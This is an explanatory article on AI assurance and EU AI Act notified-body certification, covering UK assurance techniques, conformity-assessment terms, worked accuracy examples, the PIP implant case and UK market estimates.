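# AI assurance and notified-body certification: two ways of checking AI products

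## What AI assurance is and who discusses it

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. A hospital considering software to read X-rays has the maker's description of the product but usually no good way to check it. A bank buying a model to assess mortgage applications has the same problem, as does a job applicant whose CV goes through a hiring tool. Assurance covers the tests, audits, reports and certificates that might give them a reason to believe the description, or to doubt it. The term is most common in the UK, where the government has tried to build a market and a profession around it. People in the US do much the same work, usually under other names. The European Union takes a different approach for certain products, whose makers must get a certificate before sale from a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state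 has designated.

### Measure, evaluate, communicate

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an audit of a company's books gives investors grounds to rely on figures they cannot check themselves. People in cyber security and quality management later borrowed the idea, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, applied it to AI. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (CDEI, 2021) starts from the difference between trust and trustworthiness. People may come to harm by trusting a system that does not deserve it, or lose the benefit of a trustworthy system by refusing to use it. CDEI wanted "justified trust", where people rely on a system because it is trustworthy and they have evidence that it is. This requires someone to assess whether the system is trustworthy and communicate the evidence to people with very different levels of expertise.

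The definition now in general use in the UK appeared a little over two years later, in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). It has three parts:

- Measuring means gathering data, in numbers or in words, on how a system functions. This includes its performance and its possible effects in different settings, and often also the documents on its design and management.
- Evaluating means judging the risks and effects that the data point to, for instance against benchmarks in a standard or in a regulator's guidance.
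- Communicating means putting the findings before the people who need them, in a report, a dashboard, a public statement or, in the longer run, a certificate.

An AI assurance assessor may examine the training data, the model trained on it, the product built around the model, or the organisation that uses the product and the people its decisions affect. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists regulation, standards, ethical guidelines and an organisation's own values as possible criteria. A company can therefore obtain assurance against rules it wrote itself, so the word "assured" on a product means little to a buyer who doesn't know which criteria the assessor used.

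CDEI took its structure for a single piece of assurance work from accountants, who require five elements. The first is the involvement of three parties: whoever is responsible for the thing under examination, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who will rely on the result. The other four are a subject that can be measured consistently, suitable criteria, enough relevant and reliable evidence, and a conclusion.

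### The main techniques

The UK texts describe a toolbox, and expect organisations to combine several tools according to the risk. These six come up most often.

| Technique | What the assessor does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Looks for what could go wrong for the organisation, such as bias, privacy breaches, misuse or damage to its reputation | A report that sizes the risks, as a basis for reducing them |
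| Impact assessment | Anticipates wider effects on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment | A record of likely effects and of planned mitigations |
| Bias audit | Examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias | Findings on whose outcomes differ, with recommendations |
| Compliance audit | Compares practice with internal policies, regulations and law | An account of where the organisation meets the rules and where it falls short |
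| Performance testing | Runs the system against numerical requirements set beforehand | Measured figures, such as an error rate |
| Formal verification | Uses mathematical methods to check whether a system satisfies an exact requirement | A proof that the requirement holds, or a list of errors |

CDEI arranged the techniques along a spectrum, according to how measurable their subject matter is. Impact assessment is at one end because it deals with harms that have not happened yet and requires judgement. Formal verification, at the other end, gives the firmest answers, but only to questions that can be stated precisely. CDEI's example of a question that formal verification cannot answer is whether a system's outputs are fair.

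Most AI assurance work involves both measurement and judgement. In an illustrative case from the UK government, a growing company has trained a model to sift job candidates and hires an outside auditor. The auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures the outcomes, finding that the model favours candidates who live in a certain area. Whether this is unfair bias depends on whether home address correlates with ethnicity, age or disability among these candidates, and then on what the company considers acceptable and what the law permits.

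British firms know some of these techniques much better than others. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) presents a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Of these, 98% were familiar with risk assessment and 94% with both performance testing and compliance audits, but only 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Businesses used most of the well-known techniques long before they had AI.

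### Who checks, and who checks the checker

Much of the discussion of AI assurance borrows vocabulary that engineers and regulators already used. The reference text is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that consists mostly of definitions. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. It is first-party when the provider of the product does it, second-party when someone with a user's interest in the product does it (typically a buyer), and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

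These labels can be confusing because they depend on who controls the work and whose interest it serves. An outside consultant who runs an internal audit under the company's control is still doing first-party work. A regulator that acts to protect consumers can count as a second party, because it represents the users' interest.

The statement at the end of an assessment has a different name depending on who makes it. A provider issues a declaration, and a third party issues a certification. A third party's statement about an assessor's competence and impartiality is called an accreditation. ISO/IEC has no special term for a buyer's statement.

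Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show how the pieces connect:

1. A standards body, a regulator or a buyer writes down the requirements.
2. An assessor collects evidence by testing, inspection or audit.
3. Someone reviews the evidence and decides whether the product meets the requirements.
4. If it does, the responsible body issues a declaration or a certificate.
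5. Where the scheme calls for it, the assessor repeats some of the checks later, which is known as surveillance.
6. An accreditation body examines the assessor.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the UK's sole national accreditation body. A company might ask a certification body accredited by UKAS to assess its AI management against an international standard. No higher body accredits UKAS in the same way. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant standard, and some are also assessed by their peers.

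A weakness early in this chain carries through to the end. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose standard covers only the electrical safety of the cord. Even an honest certificate would not cover the heating element. The problem is worse for AI because many of the standards are new or unfinished. The UK government wrote that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and then conceded in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that technical standards for AI systems and for their assessors were still developing. Some of what firms sell as AI assurance is therefore probably advice by the government's definition.

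Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's own declaration adequate where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter false declarations, or where bad products can be taken off the market. CDEI was more doubtful about self-checking for AI. It argued that the commercial interests of developers and buyers would often make their own checks insufficient, and that a company could commission only the assessments that would help its reputation.

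Third parties have conflicts of interest too, since the company under audit often pays the auditor. Some respondents to a US government consultation warned that auditors may satisfy every formal rule of independence and still be captured by their clients, as NTIA reported in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024). The auditor in the recruitment case above later helps the developers fix the model, so it would be judging its own repairs if it audited the model again. EU law on the largest online platforms addresses this by taking account of the services an auditor sold to the platform in the 12 months before the audit.

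### Is the claim true, and is the product good enough?

The agency behind that consultation, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is part of the US Department of Commerce. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) says the purpose of assurance is to let outsiders judge whether the claims about a system are supported, whether the system meets baseline criteria for trustworthy AI, or both. A single test can show that a system meets the criteria but that the claims about it are unsupported, or the reverse.

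Suppose a vendor sells software that flags a disease on medical scans, and claims a sensitivity of 95%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software finds:

sensitivity = true cases found ÷ all true cases

A tester runs the software on scans from 200 patients who have the disease. It flags 180 of them, so the measured sensitivity is 90%. Another 200 patients would have given a slightly different figure, so the tester also reports a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Here the interval runs from about 85% to 94%.

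The claimed 95% lies outside that range. If the true sensitivity were 95%, the tester would expect around 10 misses in 200 cases, and would see 20 or more in fewer than three out of a thousand such tests. So the claim fails, at least for patients like these. The vendor's own trial may well have produced 95% on an easier set of scans, so the vendor has not necessarily lied.

A buyer might need a sensitivity of at least 80%, perhaps because a radiologist will read every scan anyway. Even the bottom of the interval, 85%, clears that minimum, so the buyer can reasonably accept the product (and ask for a lower price). A buyer with a minimum of 95% should turn it down. For a buyer with a minimum of 88%, the measured 90% is high enough but the interval reaches below 88%, so a larger test would be sensible. In the accountants' terms, the three buyers have the same subject and evidence but reach different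 conclusions because their criteria differ.

The size of the test also matters. If the tester had used 20 cases and the software had found 18, the figure would still be 90%, but the interval would run from roughly 68% to 99%. That range is consistent with the vendor's claim, but also with a product that falls short of the 80% minimum.

Even the larger test leaves a good deal unknown. If most of the 200 patients had advanced disease, which is easier to spot, the software will probably do worse on early cases. It also matters how doctors established that these patients had the disease. And because every patient was ill, the test doesn't measure false alarms, so a useless program that flagged every scan would score 100% on sensitivity.

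The setting may also differ. A hospital may see different results if it has older scanners, another mix of patients, or staff who have learned to ignore the alerts. The UK government's Central Digital and Data Office warns in *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) that AI systems can work well in a lab and fail in real-world conditions.

The 90% applies only to the version the tester ran. If the vendor changes the model next month, nobody has measured the new version. CDDO therefore treats testing as something to continue through deployment and monitoring. This resembles what the older vocabulary of certification calls surveillance, which keeps a certificate valid.

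Two ISO/IEC terms, verification and validation, roughly fit the two questions. Verification confirms that a claim is truthful, and can apply to results already obtained. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, including a future one. Checking the vendor's 95% figure is mostly verification, while the buyer's decision is closer to validation and needs evidence from a setting like the buyer's own.

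### Who uses the term, and what others call it

The UK government uses "AI assurance" as an official term. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has kept publishing on AI assurance. The Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory jointly run a hub for AI standards. The professional body BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, has called for a register of AI assurance professionals, according to the UK government's 2025 roadmap.

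Usage varies even within the UK government. CDDO uses "testing" for checks on a whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it, and treats assurance as the confidence that the two together provide. In the 2024 introduction, evaluation is one part of assurance.

The fullest American treatment of the term is NTIA's report of March 2024. The agency had published 34 questions the year before and received more than 1,440 comments. About 175 came from organisations, nearly half of them in industry. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines assurance slightly differently from the UK government, as the product of certain practices rather than as a process. It says this product can give "justified confidence" that a system works in context in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed. NTIA credited CDEI for part of the definition and took the phrase "justified confidence" from MITRE, a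 non-profit that runs research centres for US federal agencies, including the defence department. MITRE's phrase goes back to international standards for software assurance.

NTIA also treated assurance as one part of accountability. Audits and disclosures supply information, and regulators, courts and customers then decide whether a company that has lost trust faces consequences. NTIA recommended that the federal government require its suppliers and contractors to follow sound assurance practices. The report was part of the Biden administration's AI policy, and President Trump revoked that policy's central executive order in January 2025.

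British, American and international texts define "audit" and "conformity assessment" differently. NTIA used "audit" only for independent evaluations. The older ISO/IEC definition, which Carnahan and Phelps quote, also described an audit as independent, but the 2020 edition dropped the word "independent", so under the current standard a company can audit itself. ISO/IEC uses "conformity assessment" as the umbrella term for testing, audit, certification and accreditation, and the maker of a product can perform it. The UK government lists conformity assessment as one technique among several, and in one passage describes it as the work of an independent body. NTIA considered an audit broader than a conformity assessment. The difference matters in practice because under the EU's AI Act many makers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

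NIST does a large share of the American technical work and prefers its own abbreviation, TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In August 2026 it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method by which an organisation designs an evaluation around its own objectives instead of using a one-size-fits-all test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces another 2026 draft, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

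American accountants are familiar with the word "assurance". Their professional body, the AICPA, told NTIA that AI auditors should have professional licences, ethical standards and independent quality control. The accountancy firm PwC asked that every report specify the type of assurance, the scope of the work and the framework behind it, which would address much of the worry about using the word "assured" without explanation. In October 2026 the AICPA began offering a certification for AI systems and agents jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

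Usage varies among non-profits and academics. Partnership on AI (2026) defines assurance much as the UK does, and includes work by a developer's own staff as well as by outsiders. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "assessment" instead. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside checks could protect AI companies more than people. At Carnegie Mellon University, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use the British term, "assurance", for the framework they present in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They built it partly because few existing resources cover both the process of making and deploying a system and its outcomes. State legislators have begun to use the term "independent verification".

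AI assurance includes both technical and non-technical work, although it is often described as non-technical governance, paperwork and advice alongside technical certification. DSIT found two main groups of products on the British market: technical tools for assessing AI systems, and consulting, training and procedural help. Official lists of assurance techniques include performance testing and mathematical proof, and the UK government also calls for techniques "beyond purely technical solutions".

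## Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for sifting job applicants, scoring borrowers or identifying people by their faces, as well as AI that keeps certain products safe. Before sale, the provider of such a system (the company or public body that develops it, or sells it under its own name) must put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles.

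Providers will carry out most of these assessments themselves, and only some systems will need a notified body. No system needs one under the Act yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Which systems need a notified body

Article 43 of the Act assigns each system a procedure based on why it counts as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of eight areas that starts with biometrics, or because it belongs to a product that EU law already regulates.

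| System | Procedure | Outside assessor before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has applied harmonised standards in full | Provider chooses between internal control and Annex VII | Optional |
| Biometric system whose provider has not done so | Annex VII | Notified body |
| System for another Annex III use, such as hiring or credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
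| AI in a product such as a lift or a medical device | The product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on the product's law |

The biometric systems on the list identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or infer their emotions. The list excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock.

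A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management, gives no such presumption unless the EU adopts and cites it. If the standards organisations fail to produce a standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption.

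According to *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the biometric provider must go to a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if it has not applied common specifications that were available. It must also do so for any part of a standard that the Commission published with a restriction. Otherwise it may assess itself, and no outsider confirms before sale that it followed the standard in full. The exemption therefore depends a good deal on the provider's honesty and skill.

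The market surveillance authority (the regulator that oversees products already on sale) itself acts as the notified body when a biometric system for police forces, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions goes through Annex VII. For EU institutions, this authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

Providers always use internal control in the other seven areas of Annex III, which include education, employment, essential services such as credit, and the administration of justice. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation, without sending anything to an assessor. The recruitment and mortgage models used above as examples of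 AI assurance would both take this route.

*Recital 125* gives the legislators' reasons for requiring an outside check of face recognition systems but not hiring tools. Professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and the risks outside that field are different, so the legislators limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". This reasoning is partly about the assessors, and it shows only that few people were qualified to replace self-assessment in 2024, not that self-assessment works for hiring tools. The Commission may later extend the notified-body procedure to the other areas, and must take into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

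AI inside regulated products is assessed under the product's own law. Annex I of the Act lists these laws, and Section A covers toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and several other product groups. An AI system in one of these groups is high-risk if the product's law requires third-party assessment and the system is either the product itself or a safety component of it. The assessor who examines the product then checks, in the same procedure, whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements, and also examines the provider's quality management system.

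Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Adding AI to a product does not by itself create a duty to hire a notified body. If a product with AI also falls under Annex III, the assessment procedure in the product law takes priority.

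### How a body gets its designation

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, contains the current rules on designating notified bodies. Each member state has at least one notifying authority, which selects and monitors these bodies.

1. An assessment organisation applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. It describes the procedures and types of AI system it claims to be competent in, and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one.
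2. The authority, or the national accreditation body on its behalf, checks the applicant against the Act's requirements. An applicant without accreditation has to supply documentary evidence for each of them.
3. Different officials from those who did the checking decide whether to notify the body.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it isn't. The Commission settles any objection.
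5. The Commission gives the body an identification number and adds it to a public list.

A designation covers only certain types of system, identified by codes in Annex XIV, which the EU added in July 2026. A body that wants to assess face recognition would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) has no code of its own and comes under "other emerging AI technologies".

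A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, and may not do consultancy that would conflict with their judgement. If the auditor in the recruitment example were a notified body, it could not both assess and repair the model.

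A notified body must have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff who understand data and the relevant AI systems. It can subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for that work and must have enough expertise of its own to judge it. It must also carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability.

The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation if the body fails to meet its requirements. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the designation itself if the member state fails to act. After a withdrawal, certificates that the body properly issued stay valid for nine months, provided the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The national authority can extend this, three months at a time, by up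 to a year.

The provider chooses and pays the notified body, as manufacturers do under other EU product laws. As in private auditing, a strict assessor may lose customers to a more lenient one. To counter this, the Act requires a provider to declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, and requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. A provider can still take a rejected system to a second assessor, but that assessor should know about the rejection.

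A different arrangement applies to AI systems that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, supervises directly. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms. If one of these systems needs third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The Commission's role should weaken the body's incentive to please the provider, although the provider still pays the body directly.

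### The assessment step by step

Suppose a company sells a system that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned fans. The customer is a private club, and the company hasn't applied harmonised standards in full, so it must follow the procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act.

The company submits two applications. One covers its quality management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its AI. The other covers the stadium system's technical documentation. The notified body decides whether the quality system meets the Act's requirements and sends the company its decision with reasons. If the company later wants to change the quality system or add another AI product to it, the company must tell the notified body, which decides whether a reassessment is needed.

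The technical documentation describes how the company built and tested the system. The European Commission's *Annex 4* calls for the metrics used to measure accuracy and robustness, information about the test data, and test logs and reports with dates and signatures. The notified body reads all this and can then go further:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary, if appropriate through a remote connection.
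- It can require the company to supply more evidence or run more tests.
- If the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests of its own, "as appropriate".
- It gets access to the model, including its parameters, only if it gives reasons and has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking.

Whether the notified body runs its own tests therefore depends on whether it is satisfied with the provider's. If the provider's reports look thorough, the notified body can issue a certificate without running the software. It has then checked the reasoning and the paperwork but relied on the provider's test results. This may be adequate when the reports are honest and detailed enough for an expert to spot a weak test, but it is a poor defence against fabricated results.

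If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. If the notified body refuses to issue one, it must give detailed reasons, and the company can appeal. If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

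A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment, each time by up to the same maximum. It also audits the company periodically to check that the company is following the approved quality system. The company must let the auditors into the premises where it designs and tests its AI, and the auditors may run additional tests on certified systems. If a system no longer meets the requirements and the company doesn't fix it in time, the notified body suspends, withdraws or restricts the certificate.

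The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change to a certified system that could affect its compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or whether the change is a "substantial modification", which needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment do not count as substantial. A distributor or customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

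### Where the assessor has to look at claims

Much of this procedure concerns documents and processes, but the Act also requires the provider to state how accurate its system is. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the information in those instructions to be complete and correct, and to include the accuracy the provider tested for, the accuracy a customer can expect, and any known circumstances that could change it. A false accuracy figure therefore breaches the requirements, and a notified body that finds one should refuse the certificate.

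The Act sets no numerical minimum for accuracy, so it is harder to judge whether the product is good enough than whether the claim is true. In Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, the legislators explain that the level of accuracy should suit the product's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. They also urge providers to avoid misleading statements about performance.

A figure can be true and still mislead. Say that 40,000 people enter the stadium, 20 of whom are banned. The system recognises 18 of the 20, and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 40 people. It has made 42 mistakes in 40,000 decisions:

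accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions = 39,958 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 99.9%

The company could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.9%. But only 18 of the 58 people the system flags are banned, so about seven in ten alerts are wrong. A system that never raised an alert would make 20 mistakes and be 99.95% accurate. If the rate of false alerts tripled to 0.3%, the stewards would stop about 120 innocent people per match, but accuracy would only fall to 99.7%. A competent assessor would want the company to declare the share of banned fans it finds and the rate of false alerts separately.

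False alerts this rare also take a large test to measure. If the true rate of false alerts were 0.1%, a test on 3,000 people who aren't banned would still produce none about 5% of the time. So the company needs to test roughly 3,000 such people, with no false alerts, to say with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. A notified body can check this calculation from the test report alone. It would probably need to look at the data to find out whether the 3,000 faces resembled the club's real crowd, in bad light and with hats on.

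The average may also hide large differences between groups. The technical documentation must state how accurate the system is for the specific persons or groups the provider intends it to be used on. The instructions must also cover this "when appropriate".

Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, an annotated copy of the Act, gives the legal definition of "intended purpose", which covers uses described in promotional and sales materials as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. If a company says in its brochure that the system also works on children, that use arguably becomes part of the intended purpose, and the evidence ought to cover it. However, Annex VII doesn't list brochures among the documents in the application, so a notified body that reads only those documents could miss a claim made only on the company's website.

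### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

The system has been late from the start. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for AI in products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, after consultations had brought up delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies and a lack of harmonised standards. The outcome is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which they adopted on 8 July 2026 and which entered into force on 27 July. These are the dates that matter for conformity assessment:

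| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where a product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses, including biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the listed product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |
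| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply, even if they were on the market before the rules started |

The regulation also leaves fewer products in the scheme. It removes machinery from Section A of Annex I, and the Commission will instead write AI requirements into the machinery law. Components that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger someone.

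Systems already on the market before the deadline do not need a certificate unless their design changes significantly. If the stadium company sells its first unit in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without a certificate, while a competitor that launches a month later needs one. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid large improvements afterwards, though few software companies can go long without changing a product.

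The AI Act is unclear about how long existing notified bodies can rely on its transitional rule. A body that already certifies medical devices or lifts may assess the AI in them under the Act, if its earlier designation included a check of its independence and competence. In the preamble, the legislators describe this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028, half a year before the rules for AI in products begin. The binding article sets only a deadline to apply for designation and doesn't state that the power lapses then. The article should prevail over the preamble, but it would help if the Commission clarified this.

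The European Parliament and Council gave the "delayed availability" of standards as a reason for the new dates. VDE, a German technology association that also runs a testing and certification business, describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, which is meant to give notified bodies a common framework with assessment phases and types of evidence for each requirement. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has issued no common specifications, every new biometric system will need a notified body. Late standards therefore increase the demand for assessors, who are in short supply. The provider of a hiring tool does its own assessment with or without standards, but without them it has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate.

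Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Act since August 2025. The preamble to the July 2026 regulation still describes the national framework for conformity assessment as delayed, so the number of designations was probably small, though the regulation gives no count. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate the bodies. The European Commission has planned guidelines on the competences assessors need and on the procedure. The legislators tried to speed up designation by letting a body submit a single application under the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for it.

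### The PIP breast implants

The AI Act's notified bodies have no track record yet, but EU product law has used notified bodies for decades. The best-known failure involved silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). From the late 1990s, PIP's notified body under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into the highest risk class, it also approved the design file. It did not certify individual implants.

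The file specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the company went into liquidation within weeks. By then hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never checked PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

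Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a careless one must compensate them. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had evidence that the device might not comply.

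French courts reached the opposite conclusion. In October 2018 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned an appeal ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent. The same certificates and directive led to compensation in one country but not the other. The difference is perhaps unsurprising, because the EU court's test depends on which warning signs the auditors saw or should have noticed, and national courts judge that on the evidence before them.

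The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 closed much of the gap. Notified bodies must now audit device makers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they test samples of the product. For the highest-risk class, they also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material a company has bought matches the number of devices it has made. This check might well have caught PIP, which was buying far too little of the approved gel.

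The AI Act's audit requirements are weaker than those of the 2017 medical device rules, although it was written seven years later. Annex VII requires "periodic" audits but sets no interval, does not mention unannounced visits, and makes further tests of certified systems optional. A provider could, like PIP, submit one product for assessment and sell customers a cheaper one, and swapping models is easier than hiding barrels of silicone. A notified body could detect the swap by comparing a customer's copy with the certified version, but Annex VII doesn't require it to. AI in medical devices will still get the stricter audits of the 2017 rules, while a face recognition system will get only those of Annex VII. The AI Act does require notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but whether a fan whom stewards wrongly turned away could claim on it would again depend on national law.

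## The UK plan for a third-party assurance market

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Medical devices and some other products need approval under their own laws, but a company can sell a hiring tool or a face recognition system in Britain without a certificate. Since 2021 British governments have instead encouraged a private assurance market, in which companies hire assessors because customers, investors or insurers want evidence about their AI products.

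CDEI set out this plan in its 2021 roadmap, using the cyber security industry as its model. That industry employed 43,000 full-time workers in the UK in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. CDEI expected AI assurance to become a significant industry too, given the UK's strength in legal and professional services. The policy has therefore aimed from the start both to make AI more trustworthy and to create a new industry. Progress on the second aim doesn't always bring progress on the first, because the number of assurance firms can grow even if their checks are poor.

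### How big is the market?

In 2024 DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the size of the UK's AI assurance market. Frontier estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and a gross value added of £1.01 billion, which is the value of what the firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy in. DSIT published these figures that November. Frontier also found that the UK market was larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the US, Germany and France.

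The 524 firms are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 assurance specialists and 33 "in-house adopters", which presumably do their own checks on the AI they use. The specialists are all based in the UK, are mostly very small, and account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. AI developers are the largest group, and their checks on their own models are first-party work, so the £1.01 billion covers a good deal more than independent checking.

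The workforce is also unevenly spread across firms. Specialists and AI developers employ 96% of it, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or an average of two to three each.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without explaining why it differs from the 524 companies in the minister's foreword. The wording suggests that the lower figure leaves out foreign companies that sell in the UK. It must also include some British firms for which assurance is a sideline, because it is nearly double the number of specialists.

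DSIT noted that a 2023 government study had found only 17 specialists, and concluded that this part of the market had grown significantly. It probably has, though some of the increase may come from a different way of searching for firms.

The forecasts are much less certain than the counts. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts a market of £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming growth continues at the rate of the previous five years. Reaching that size from £1.01 billion in 2024 would require growth of about 18% a year. Frontier thought this was possible even if many current barriers persisted.

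In the 2025 roadmap the government raised the figure to £18.8 billion, "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". Reaching it would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The condition concerns the use of AI in general, and the assumption is that companies with more AI will need more assurance. The government didn't explain in the roadmap how it made the estimate, and Frontier mentions only the lower figure in the summary of its study, so £18.8 billion is best read as an optimistic scenario.

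Frontier also estimated that customers might be willing to spend £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion more than the market's current turnover. The top of the range is almost five times the bottom, which suggests that little is known about demand.

### What holds the market back

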